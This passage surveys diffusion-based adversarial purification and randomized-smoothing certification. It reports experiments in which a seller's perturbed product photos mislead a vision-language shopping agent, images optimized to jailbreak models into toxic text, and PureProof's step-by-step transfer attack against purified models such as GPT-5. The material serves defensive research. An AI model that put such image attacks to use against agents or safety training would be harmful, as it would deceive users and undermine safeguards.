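Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add more noise where the classifier is looking. Their purifier finds these regions from the strength of the classifier's internal activations, which it enlarges to the size of the image and compares with a threshold. This gives a mask $M$ that is 1 in the important regions and 0 elsewhere. The noised image is

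$$x=M\odot x(t_l)+(1-M)\odot x(t_s),$$

with noise levels of $t_l=0.4$ and $t_s=0.2$ on ImageNet. Denoising has two stages. From 0.4 down to 0.2, the diffusion model rebuilds only the masked regions, and at every step the purifier fills in the rest with the input, noised to the current level. Below 0.2, the model denoises the whole image.

Pei and colleagues reported 74.5% clean accuracy and 60.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 48.2% robust accuracy for DiffPure at its best noise level. The attack used to measure robust accuracy ran for only 20 steps, with gradients from a shortened purifier.

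SSNI comes from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, and sets one noise level per image. The score model's output tends to be larger for improbable images, and Sun and colleagues found that its length grows with the size of the perturbation. SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels, takes the length $s$ of the result, and computes

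$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+e^{-(s-\mu)/\tau}} .$$

Here $t^*$ is DiffPure's usual noise level, $\mu$ is the average of $s$ over 5,000 clean images, and $b$ and $\tau$ are constants. A typical clean image has $s=\mu$ and gets half of the maximum noise level, while a very improbable image gets nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3% but barely changed its robust accuracy (48.0% to 48.6%). On ImageNet, it added 2 points to clean accuracy and 3 to robust accuracy.

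*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, a purifier that adjusts the amount of noise it adds to each image. It adds noise in small steps and, after each one, computes the image's embedding, a list of numbers that the CLIP model uses to summarize the image's content. Once two consecutive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and denoises the image.

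Fu and colleagues reported that DiffCAP restored captions and answers almost to their unattacked quality. On one captioning test, an attack at 4/255 cut the LLaVA-1.5 model's score from 115.5 to 3.1, and DiffCAP raised it to 116.9. That attack did not account for the purifier. Their adaptive tests relied on BPDA, and one of them looks weak. With another model, the captioning score was 79.9 under BPDA alone and 83.4 when the attack also averaged over random runs, although averaging should have strengthened the attack and lowered the score.

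They also prove that an attacked image regains its correct label once it contains enough noise. But the theorem assumes that the model recognizes the clean image at every noise level up to $t=1$, where the image has less than 1% weight.

### Shrinking the page to fit the diffusion model

The diffusion model in these tests works on 256-by-256-pixel images, and Divide-and-Conquer's original pipeline shrinks every input to that size. This does little harm to a photograph of a dog, but it would reduce each product photo on the shop page to about 47 by 83 pixels and make small print unreadable.

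Lin and colleagues instead cut the full-size input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purified each tile and blended the results. They also reduced Divide-and-Conquer's denoising from 200 network calls to 4. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The middle column is a check on questions they did not use to choose the settings.

| Purifier | TextVQA, 250 questions | TextVQA, held-out questions | Shop, 200 pages |
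|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, resized | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 41.5 (38.3 to 44.6) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiled | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.9) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) |
| SSNI, tiled | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.8) | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) |
| DiffCAP, tiled | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | −0.1 (−2.0 to 1.7) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) |

(The held-out set had 1,000 questions for the two versions of Divide-and-Conquer and 250 for SSNI and DiffCAP.)

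The 4.0-point loss depends on a majority vote over 20 purifications of the same photograph. A single purification loses 10.8 points on average, but the purifier garbles different words on different runs, so the vote cancels many of the errors. At 1.4 seconds per purification, the vote takes about 28 seconds per photograph. The resized version had a vote over only 8 runs, which slightly favours tiling in the comparison but can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

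Tiling preserved text much less well with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B than with Qwen3-VL-8B. The tiled purifier lowered the older model's TextVQA score by about 26 points, compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The resized purifier lowered the older model's score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the tiled one. SSNI and DiffCAP, which add less noise, lowered it by about 2 points or less. Text was also a problem in Fu and colleagues' tests, where DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean TextVQA images from 37.1% to 20.9%, and DiffCAP lowered it to 28.3%.

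### Perturbations that survive a website

A purifier that lowers clean accuracy should at least protect better than JPEG compression that lowers it by the same amount. For each kind of lightweight transformation, Lin and colleagues chose the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most without exceeding the tiled purifier's loss of 3.0 points. They attacked 60 shop pages and scored each defence on the most damaging perturbation for each page. The held-out column gives the results of repeating the test with all eight perturbations on 273 new pages, whose photos show different kinds of products.

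| Defence | Clean cost | Web-hardened | All eight | All eight, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Fewer colour levels (3 bits) | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Random noise | 2.5 | 33.8% (22.9 to 45.0) | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiled | 3.0 | 85.0% (76.7 to 92.5) | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| SSNI, tiled | 2.5 | 56.7% (43.3 to 68.3) | 56.7% | 57.1% |
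| DiffCAP, tiled | 1.0 | 31.7% (20.0 to 43.3) | 30.0% | 39.2% |

(Divide-and-Conquer scores slightly higher on all eight than on the three web-hardened perturbations alone, probably because its results vary from run to run.)

Divide-and-Conquer's lead over the best low-compute transformation was 45.0 points, with an interval from 30.8 to 55.8. The two were matched imprecisely on how much they lowered performance on clean images, since JPEG at quality 75 lowered it more than JPEG at quality 60, which can only be noise, but this makes little difference here. The most robust low-compute setting was JPEG at quality 10, which kept 68.3% and lowered clean performance by 7.5 points. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Divide-and-Conquer's lead was 50.0 points.

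The gap narrowed after the simulated website processed the photos. Divide-and-Conquer then kept 90.8%, while the best simple transformation using the same amount of compute kept 68.3%.

The comparison is also lopsided because the attacker had prepared for JPEG compression and noise but not for a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of such preparation on TextVQA. JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% against perturbations hardened on qualities from 60 to 95, but 58.5% when they added one hardened on qualities down to 10. Settling whether diffusion is really better requires an attack that is also hardened against the purifier.

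### Do the masks and estimates help?

Lin and colleagues removed Divide-and-Conquer's mask, so the whole page received the lower noise level. Robust accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On the 273 held-out pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0). Clean accuracy hardly changed. The mask may help slightly, but most of the protection comes from the noise that every part of the page receives.

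One reason could be that the mask covers only 15% of the page, too little to include all five photos, which cover about 30%. But a larger mask didn't help. With the higher noise level applied to the whole page, the purifier lost another 8.5 points of clean accuracy and its robust accuracy was 80.8%.

SSNI's noise estimate made the defense less robust than a fixed noise level of 0.175. Both had a clean accuracy of 90.5%, but under attack the fixed level kept 75.0% and SSNI only 56.7%. The difference of 18.3 points (8.3 to 30.0) was almost the same on held-out pages, at 17.9. SSNI set the noise too low because the score model did not assign the smooth perturbations a low probability. On the tiles that contained the perturbed photo, the noise level rose only from 0.078 to 0.079. Smooth changes resemble ordinary shading, which is also why they survive denoising.

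DiffCAP has a similar weakness. Its rule tests whether more noise would still change the embedding, but a robust perturbation can keep the embedding stable while it is still wrong. None of the five versions Lin and colleagues tried kept more than 35% of the attacked pages.

The estimates did better against small perturbations. At 8/255 on 126 TextVQA images, SSNI kept 84.7% and Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.6%, with overlapping intervals, while DiffCAP kept 60.6%. SSNI was designed for perturbations of this size.

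### Attacking through the purifier

For the adaptive attack, Lin and colleagues optimized perturbations on each page for 60 steps, averaging two random runs per step. They used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the tiles and every call to the diffusion model, and used BPDA for JPEG. The attack produced one ordinary and one smooth perturbation per page, and the score counts the worst of these two and the earlier grey-box perturbation.

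| Defence | Pages | Grey-box | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiled | 60 | 87.5% (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| The same with more noise outside the mask | 60 | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Random noise, stronger setting | 60 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
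| SSNI, tiled | 20 | 45.0% (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP, tiled | 20 | 25.0% (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

Divide-and-Conquer was still 49 points ahead of JPEG, so its advantage did not come only from the attacker's preparation. The stronger setting in the second row raises the noise level outside the mask from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers clean performance by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The extra noise made almost no difference against the grey-box attacker but improved the result against the adaptive one by 23 points, which suggests that much of the attacked photo often lies outside the mask. A developer who chose the noise level from grey-box tests would have seen no reason to accept the larger drop in clean performance.

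Like any measured robust accuracy, the adaptive scores are upper bounds, and an attack of more than 60 steps might lower them. Lin and colleagues checked this on 20 pages by continuing the attack to 180 steps and then restarting once with a different version of PGD. The purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2 fell another 15.0 points (2.5 to 30.0), from 95.0% to 80.0%, and Divide-and-Conquer fell 2.5 points, from 97.5% to 95.0%.

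That small loss doesn't show that the attack on Divide-and-Conquer had converged. Before the extra steps, both purifiers scored about 40 points higher in this check than in the main test, so the check must have covered unusually easy pages or only part of the attack. Lin and colleagues did not report running extra steps against the stronger setting, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table.

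The AgenticPure study also raised the attack budget to 128/255 on ten pages to test whether the gradients helped the attacker at all. Accuracy fell to 30% and 35%, so they do help. But guessing among five products would give 20% accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range, and who wants the agent to choose one particular wrong card, should be able to push accuracy below that, so better attacks are probably possible.

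The test gives the attacker an advantage by showing them the finished page. A real seller may not know which competing products will appear beside the altered photo.

### The pixels that decide the answer

The agent's choice depends on a small part of the page. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of guessing. Blanking out another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%.

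Attacks work best on these same pixels. On TextVQA, an attack that could change only the letter strokes succeeded on 64% of 50 images (50% to 76%). An attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 1 of 21. The first attack had more steps, but with equal effort it still succeeded on 50% of its images.

Purification also does its damage in the product photos. With the stronger setting, purifying only the photos reduced clean performance 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page (0.95 to 1.16, on 400 pages). Purifying everything except the photos reduced it by 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles with text reduced clean performance 1.13 times as much as purifying all the tiles (0.89 to 1.60), and purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss.

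The overlap occurs because, when the answer depends on a few letters, changing those letters is the easiest way to change the answer, whether an attacker alters them or a denoiser redraws a 3 as an 8. Errors elsewhere on the page don't affect the answer. Divide-and-Conquer adds less noise to the less important regions to preserve information, but on these inputs those regions held almost no information relevant to the answer. The defender has to accept the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on the few pixels that matter.

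A purifier can protect the agent without removing the perturbation from the photo. After Divide-and-Conquer, the median smooth perturbation still had 91% of its energy in the photo, yet the agent usually chose correctly. The purifier evidently changed the pattern enough to make it ineffective, so an adaptive attacker would have to find a pattern that better withstands those changes.

### Images that jailbreak a model

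Other attacks on vision-language models aim to make the model produce harmful text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, placed DiffPure in front of three models and attacked them with images optimized to break their safety training. They counted how often the models produced toxic text in response to 1,200 difficult prompts.

With MiniGPT-4, the rate was 35% for a clean image and 59% for an image attacked at 32/255. DiffPure with 50 noising steps lowered the attacked image's rate to 45%. This is close to the 44% for a clean image with random noise, so DiffPure seems to have removed the effect specific to the attack and left only the effect of ordinary noise.

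They therefore also fine-tuned the models' image encoders on noisy images, together with examples of safe answers. The combined defence is called DiffPure-VLM. The fine-tuned models remained vulnerable without the purifier:

| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked image after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 30% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 44% | 63% | 44% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16% | 54% | 14% |

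Wang and colleagues attribute the results to DiffPure turning an adversarial perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise. Their evidence is that the differences between the purified and the clean image have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. That distribution doesn't show where in the image the differences are, so a carefully arranged pattern could have the same distribution. The attacks were also designed without regard to the purifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for such patterns. DiffPure-VLM also resizes its input to 256 by 256 pixels, which would seriously handicap an agent that has to read text.

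*CoDefend* (2025) fine-tunes the diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images. It reports better protection than DiffPure for captioning and question answering, including against attacks not in its training data.

### PureProof: attacking a model the attacker can't see

The seller in the AgenticPure tests could compute gradients on the agent's own model, which is impossible for commercial models such as GPT-5. In *PureProof* (2026), Cao, Wang and colleagues attack purified models without access to them. The attacker picks a target picture and uses CLIP and a public diffusion model as substitutes for the real system. Each step of the attack works roughly as follows:

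1. Add noise to the current image, up to a random level of at most 150 steps out of 1,000.
2. Predict the clean image $\hat x_0$ with a single network call.
3. Add noise again, giving $\tilde x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$.
4. Change the original image so that the CLIP embedding of $\tilde x_t$ moves closer to that of the target picture.

The gradient passes through one network call instead of a whole denoising loop. Adding noise a second time favours perturbations that still work when the purifier's output varies. It also made gradients from consecutive steps more consistent.

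Cao and colleagues measured an attack's success by the CLIP similarity between the model's description and the target text. Against Qwen3-VL-8B behind DiffPure, PureProof scored 0.45, and a version of Kassis and colleagues' DiffGrad attack adapted to the same setting scored 0.36. PureProof also scored higher when the purifier was GDMP or LM, and against two other models.

These scores measure similarity, so they don't measure how often the attacks fooled the model. Even unrelated descriptions can score fairly high. In a similar test by Fu and colleagues, MiniGPT-4's descriptions of unattacked images averaged 0.42 against randomly chosen target captions. The two tests used different images and targets, but a score of 0.45 could still mean that many attacks on Qwen3-VL failed.

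In one example printed in *PureProof*, GPT-5 described a clean photograph as a green chameleon on a leaf. It described the attacked version as a bathroom sink area, even after DiffPure had purified the image. *PureProof* uses ordinary photographs and purifiers at their usual resolution, so its results don't show how well the attack would work against a tiled purifier on a shop page.

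## Denoised smoothing: purification with a provable guarantee

The robust accuracies so far are upper limits, whereas denoised smoothing gives a lower limit. It adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain l2 length can change the result, even one designed to defeat this defence.

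### From a vote to a radius

The theorem comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For any classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the winning class with a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every $x+\delta$ with

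$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p=0.99$ it gives 2.33, so with $\sigma=0.25$ the certified radius is 0.58.

Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often the classifier returns that class. From this count they compute a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. For example, if the classifier returns that class for 99,100 copies, the bound is about 0.99. If the bound is below one half, the system abstains.

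The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, which allows a radius of $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000. A unanimous vote over ten purifications, the number used in the DiffHammer tests, would give a bound of 0.501 and a radius of almost zero.

### Why any denoiser will do

Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $f$ assigns the winning class to a share $p$ of the original cloud, its share of the moved cloud is smallest when the boundary of $f$ is a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$. In that worst case, the share is

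$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 is two standard deviations long, so the share can fall from 99% to 63% at worst, which is still a majority. It can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.58.

This is the worst case over every possible function, so $f$ may include a denoiser, even a random one whose weights the attacker knows. A bad denoiser lowers $p$, which shrinks the radius or makes the system abstain, but the guarantee still holds. Useless gradients can't inflate the result either, because the calculation doesn't use gradients. But the guarantee does require that the attacker can't predict or influence the noise.

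DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so the theorem would apply to a vote over many of its outputs. But at DiffPure's usual noise level on CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 is about ten noise standard deviations long, and a vote over 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8 standard deviations.

### One step with an off-the-shelf diffusion model

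Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced that denoiser with a public diffusion model, so they didn't have to train anything.

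The diffusion model expects an image multiplied by $\sqrt\alpha$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha$. Multiplying the noisy copy by $\sqrt\alpha$ produces exactly this mixture if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles $\sigma$. A $\sigma$ of 0.25 therefore requires $\alpha=1/(1+0.5^2)=0.8$. On the standard noise schedule, this corresponds to $t^*\approx0.145$, compared with DiffPure's 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The other usual values of $\sigma$, 0.5 and 1, correspond to $t^*$ of about 0.26 and 0.40.

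The network then predicts the finished image in a single call. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on images denoised in the usual many steps. Each of those steps adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model replaces it with invented detail. The randomness seems to hurt accuracy more than the number of steps does. With a deterministic sampler that made 35 network calls, a Wide-ResNet classified 73% of denoised CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\sigma=0.5$, compared with 64% for the single call. But certification with that sampler would require about 35 times as much computation.

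### DensePure and DiffSmooth

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) kept the random multi-step denoising and added a second vote. It denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each, and the most frequent label becomes that copy's vote. Taking more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without.

They also studied an idealized purifier that returns the most probable clean image. It prefers the original $x_0$ to another image $x_0'$ when the attacked image $x_a$ satisfies

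$$(x_a-x_0)^\top(x_0'-x_0)<\sigma^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0')}+\tfrac12\|x_0'-x_0\|^2 .$$

The boundary lies halfway between the two images if they are equally probable, and closer to $x_0'$ if $x_0$ is more probable. The purifier can also succeed by returning a different image of the right class, so the safe region may be larger than any ball around $x_0$. But the probabilities of real photographs are unknown, and DensePure's certified radii come from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

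*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoises each copy only once. It then makes several slightly noisy versions of the result and averages the classifier's confidence over them, using a classifier trained on noisy images. Denoising takes most of the time, so the extra versions add relatively little. For one ImageNet picture, denoising 10,000 copies took 553 seconds, and the whole certification took 564 seconds with one noisy version per copy and 776 with 21.

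### Certified accuracy by radius

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and certifies up to a given l2 radius. The first table covers ImageNet, and each entry uses the noise setting that worked best at that radius. The clean column gives accuracy at the settings used for radii 0.5 and 3.

| ImageNet | Classifier | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
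| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | ResNet-50 | 67%, 44% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large | 83%, 60% | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| DensePure | BEiT large | 84%, 68% | 78% | 67% | 55% | 42% | 26% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT large | 84%, 51% | 77% | 63% | 53% | 38% | 25% |

DensePure scores an average of 12 points higher than Carlini and colleagues' method in this table, but only 7 points higher in the DensePure paper. For that paper, Xiao and colleagues re-ran the earlier method and got higher scores than Carlini and colleagues had published.

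DiffSmooth's lead at radius 1.5 depends on how many noisy copies it uses. When Zhang and colleagues limited it to the same number of classifier calls as the earlier method, its certified accuracy fell from 53% to 40%. That limit left only 2,000 noisy copies, which can certify a radius of at most $2.7\sigma$, or 1.35 at $\sigma=0.5$. DiffSmooth therefore had to use $\sigma=1$ to reach 1.5, which lowered its accuracy.

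Carlini and colleagues' large improvement over Cohen and colleagues comes mostly from the classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained BEiT on noisy images and used it without a denoiser. Its certified accuracy was 70%, 52%, 38%, 32% and 17% at the five radii, about the same as with the diffusion model. With a ResNet-50, the one-step diffusion denoiser did no better than noise training at most radii. The denoiser's main benefit is that developers can leave the classifier unchanged.

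### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give up this benefit to gain accuracy. To find noise that the diffusion model removes badly, they take a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. This adversarial training targets the denoiser's mistakes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about attacks.

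| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | ViT | 77% | 63% | 45% | 32% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | ViT | 79% | 66% | 49% | 36% |
| DensePure | ViT | 77% | 65% | 50% | 37% |
| DiffSmooth, with extra training data | ResNet-110 | 76% | 66% | 57% | 44% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 70% | 63% | 55% | 47% |

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller version of BEiT and reached a certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 56% at 1.5 and 29% at 3. The results at 1.5 and 3 are the highest here, but the test used only 100 images, so the standard error is about five points.

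In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merged the denoiser and classifier into one network. They trained it to produce similar internal representations for neighbouring points on a diffusion path, from noisy to clean, and then fine-tuned it on class labels. On ImageNet, it beat Carlini and colleagues' method by an average of 5.3 points, and by up to 11.6 at larger radii, using about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

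No single noise setting suits both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses a setting for each image and proves that the guarantee holds if that setting stays constant throughout the certified region. Otherwise, an attacker could change the noise setting by changing the image.

### Which attacks the radius covers

Within an l2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8/255 each. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74, which is outside the radius of 0.58 in the first example. With $\sigma=0.25$, certifying a radius of 1.74 would take about four trillion noisy copies, all classified correctly.

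More noise makes it possible to certify images against every perturbation within 8/255. At $\sigma=0.5$, DiffSmooth certified 27% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, which covers all such perturbations, but its clean accuracy was only 50%. By comparison, the upper limit for DiffPure at 8/255 is about 46%.

On ImageNet, changing every channel of every pixel by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 6.1. Even with $\sigma=1$, the l2 radius certified from 10,000 noisy copies is at most 3.2. Adversarial patches usually produce much longer perturbations, and an attack limited only by perceptual similarity has no fixed l2 length.

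### Is it practical?

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues set certified methods aside as impractical. Running times support that judgment for certification itself. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 processor, so certifying one image takes about two minutes. Lei and colleagues timed DensePure at 52 minutes for one ImageNet image. They probably timed a lighter version, because DensePure's main setting needs 400 network calls for each of 10,000 copies, which would take about 61 hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

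However, a developer can certify a set of test images in advance and use a much smaller vote in operation. A vote over 100 one-step denoisings takes about as many network calls as a single DiffPure run on CIFAR-10. Smaller votes lead to more abstentions. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system abstained on 12% of unattacked images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also make the system abstain, since the guarantee only rules out wrong answers, apart from a small chance of sampling error. In the example with a radius of 0.58, a perturbation of length 0.57 could reduce the majority to 52%, and a vote over 100 copies would then almost always be too close to call.

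The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. The BEiT classifier scores 88.6% on ImageNet by itself, 82.8% with the diffusion denoiser at $\sigma=0.25$, and 60.0% at $\sigma=1$. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also criticizes smoothing for certifying robustness only to small attacks while still lowering accuracy on legitimate images.

*LipNeXt* (2026) cites the remaining chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1% per image, as a drawback of smoothing. Its alternative limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a guarantee without random sampling. A stricter confidence level reduces the chance of error in smoothing, but the system then needs more noisy copies to certify the same radius.

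*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the network calls by estimating mathematically how noise affects the classifier's output. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds, but their method treats the network as roughly linear around the image, an approximation meant for small noise. At $\sigma=0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. If the approximation is wrong, drawing more samples from it won't correct the error. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling the network itself.

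The best argument for certification is that new attacks can't lower a certified accuracy, whereas they did lower the accuracy reported for DiffPure. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, and that result still holds.
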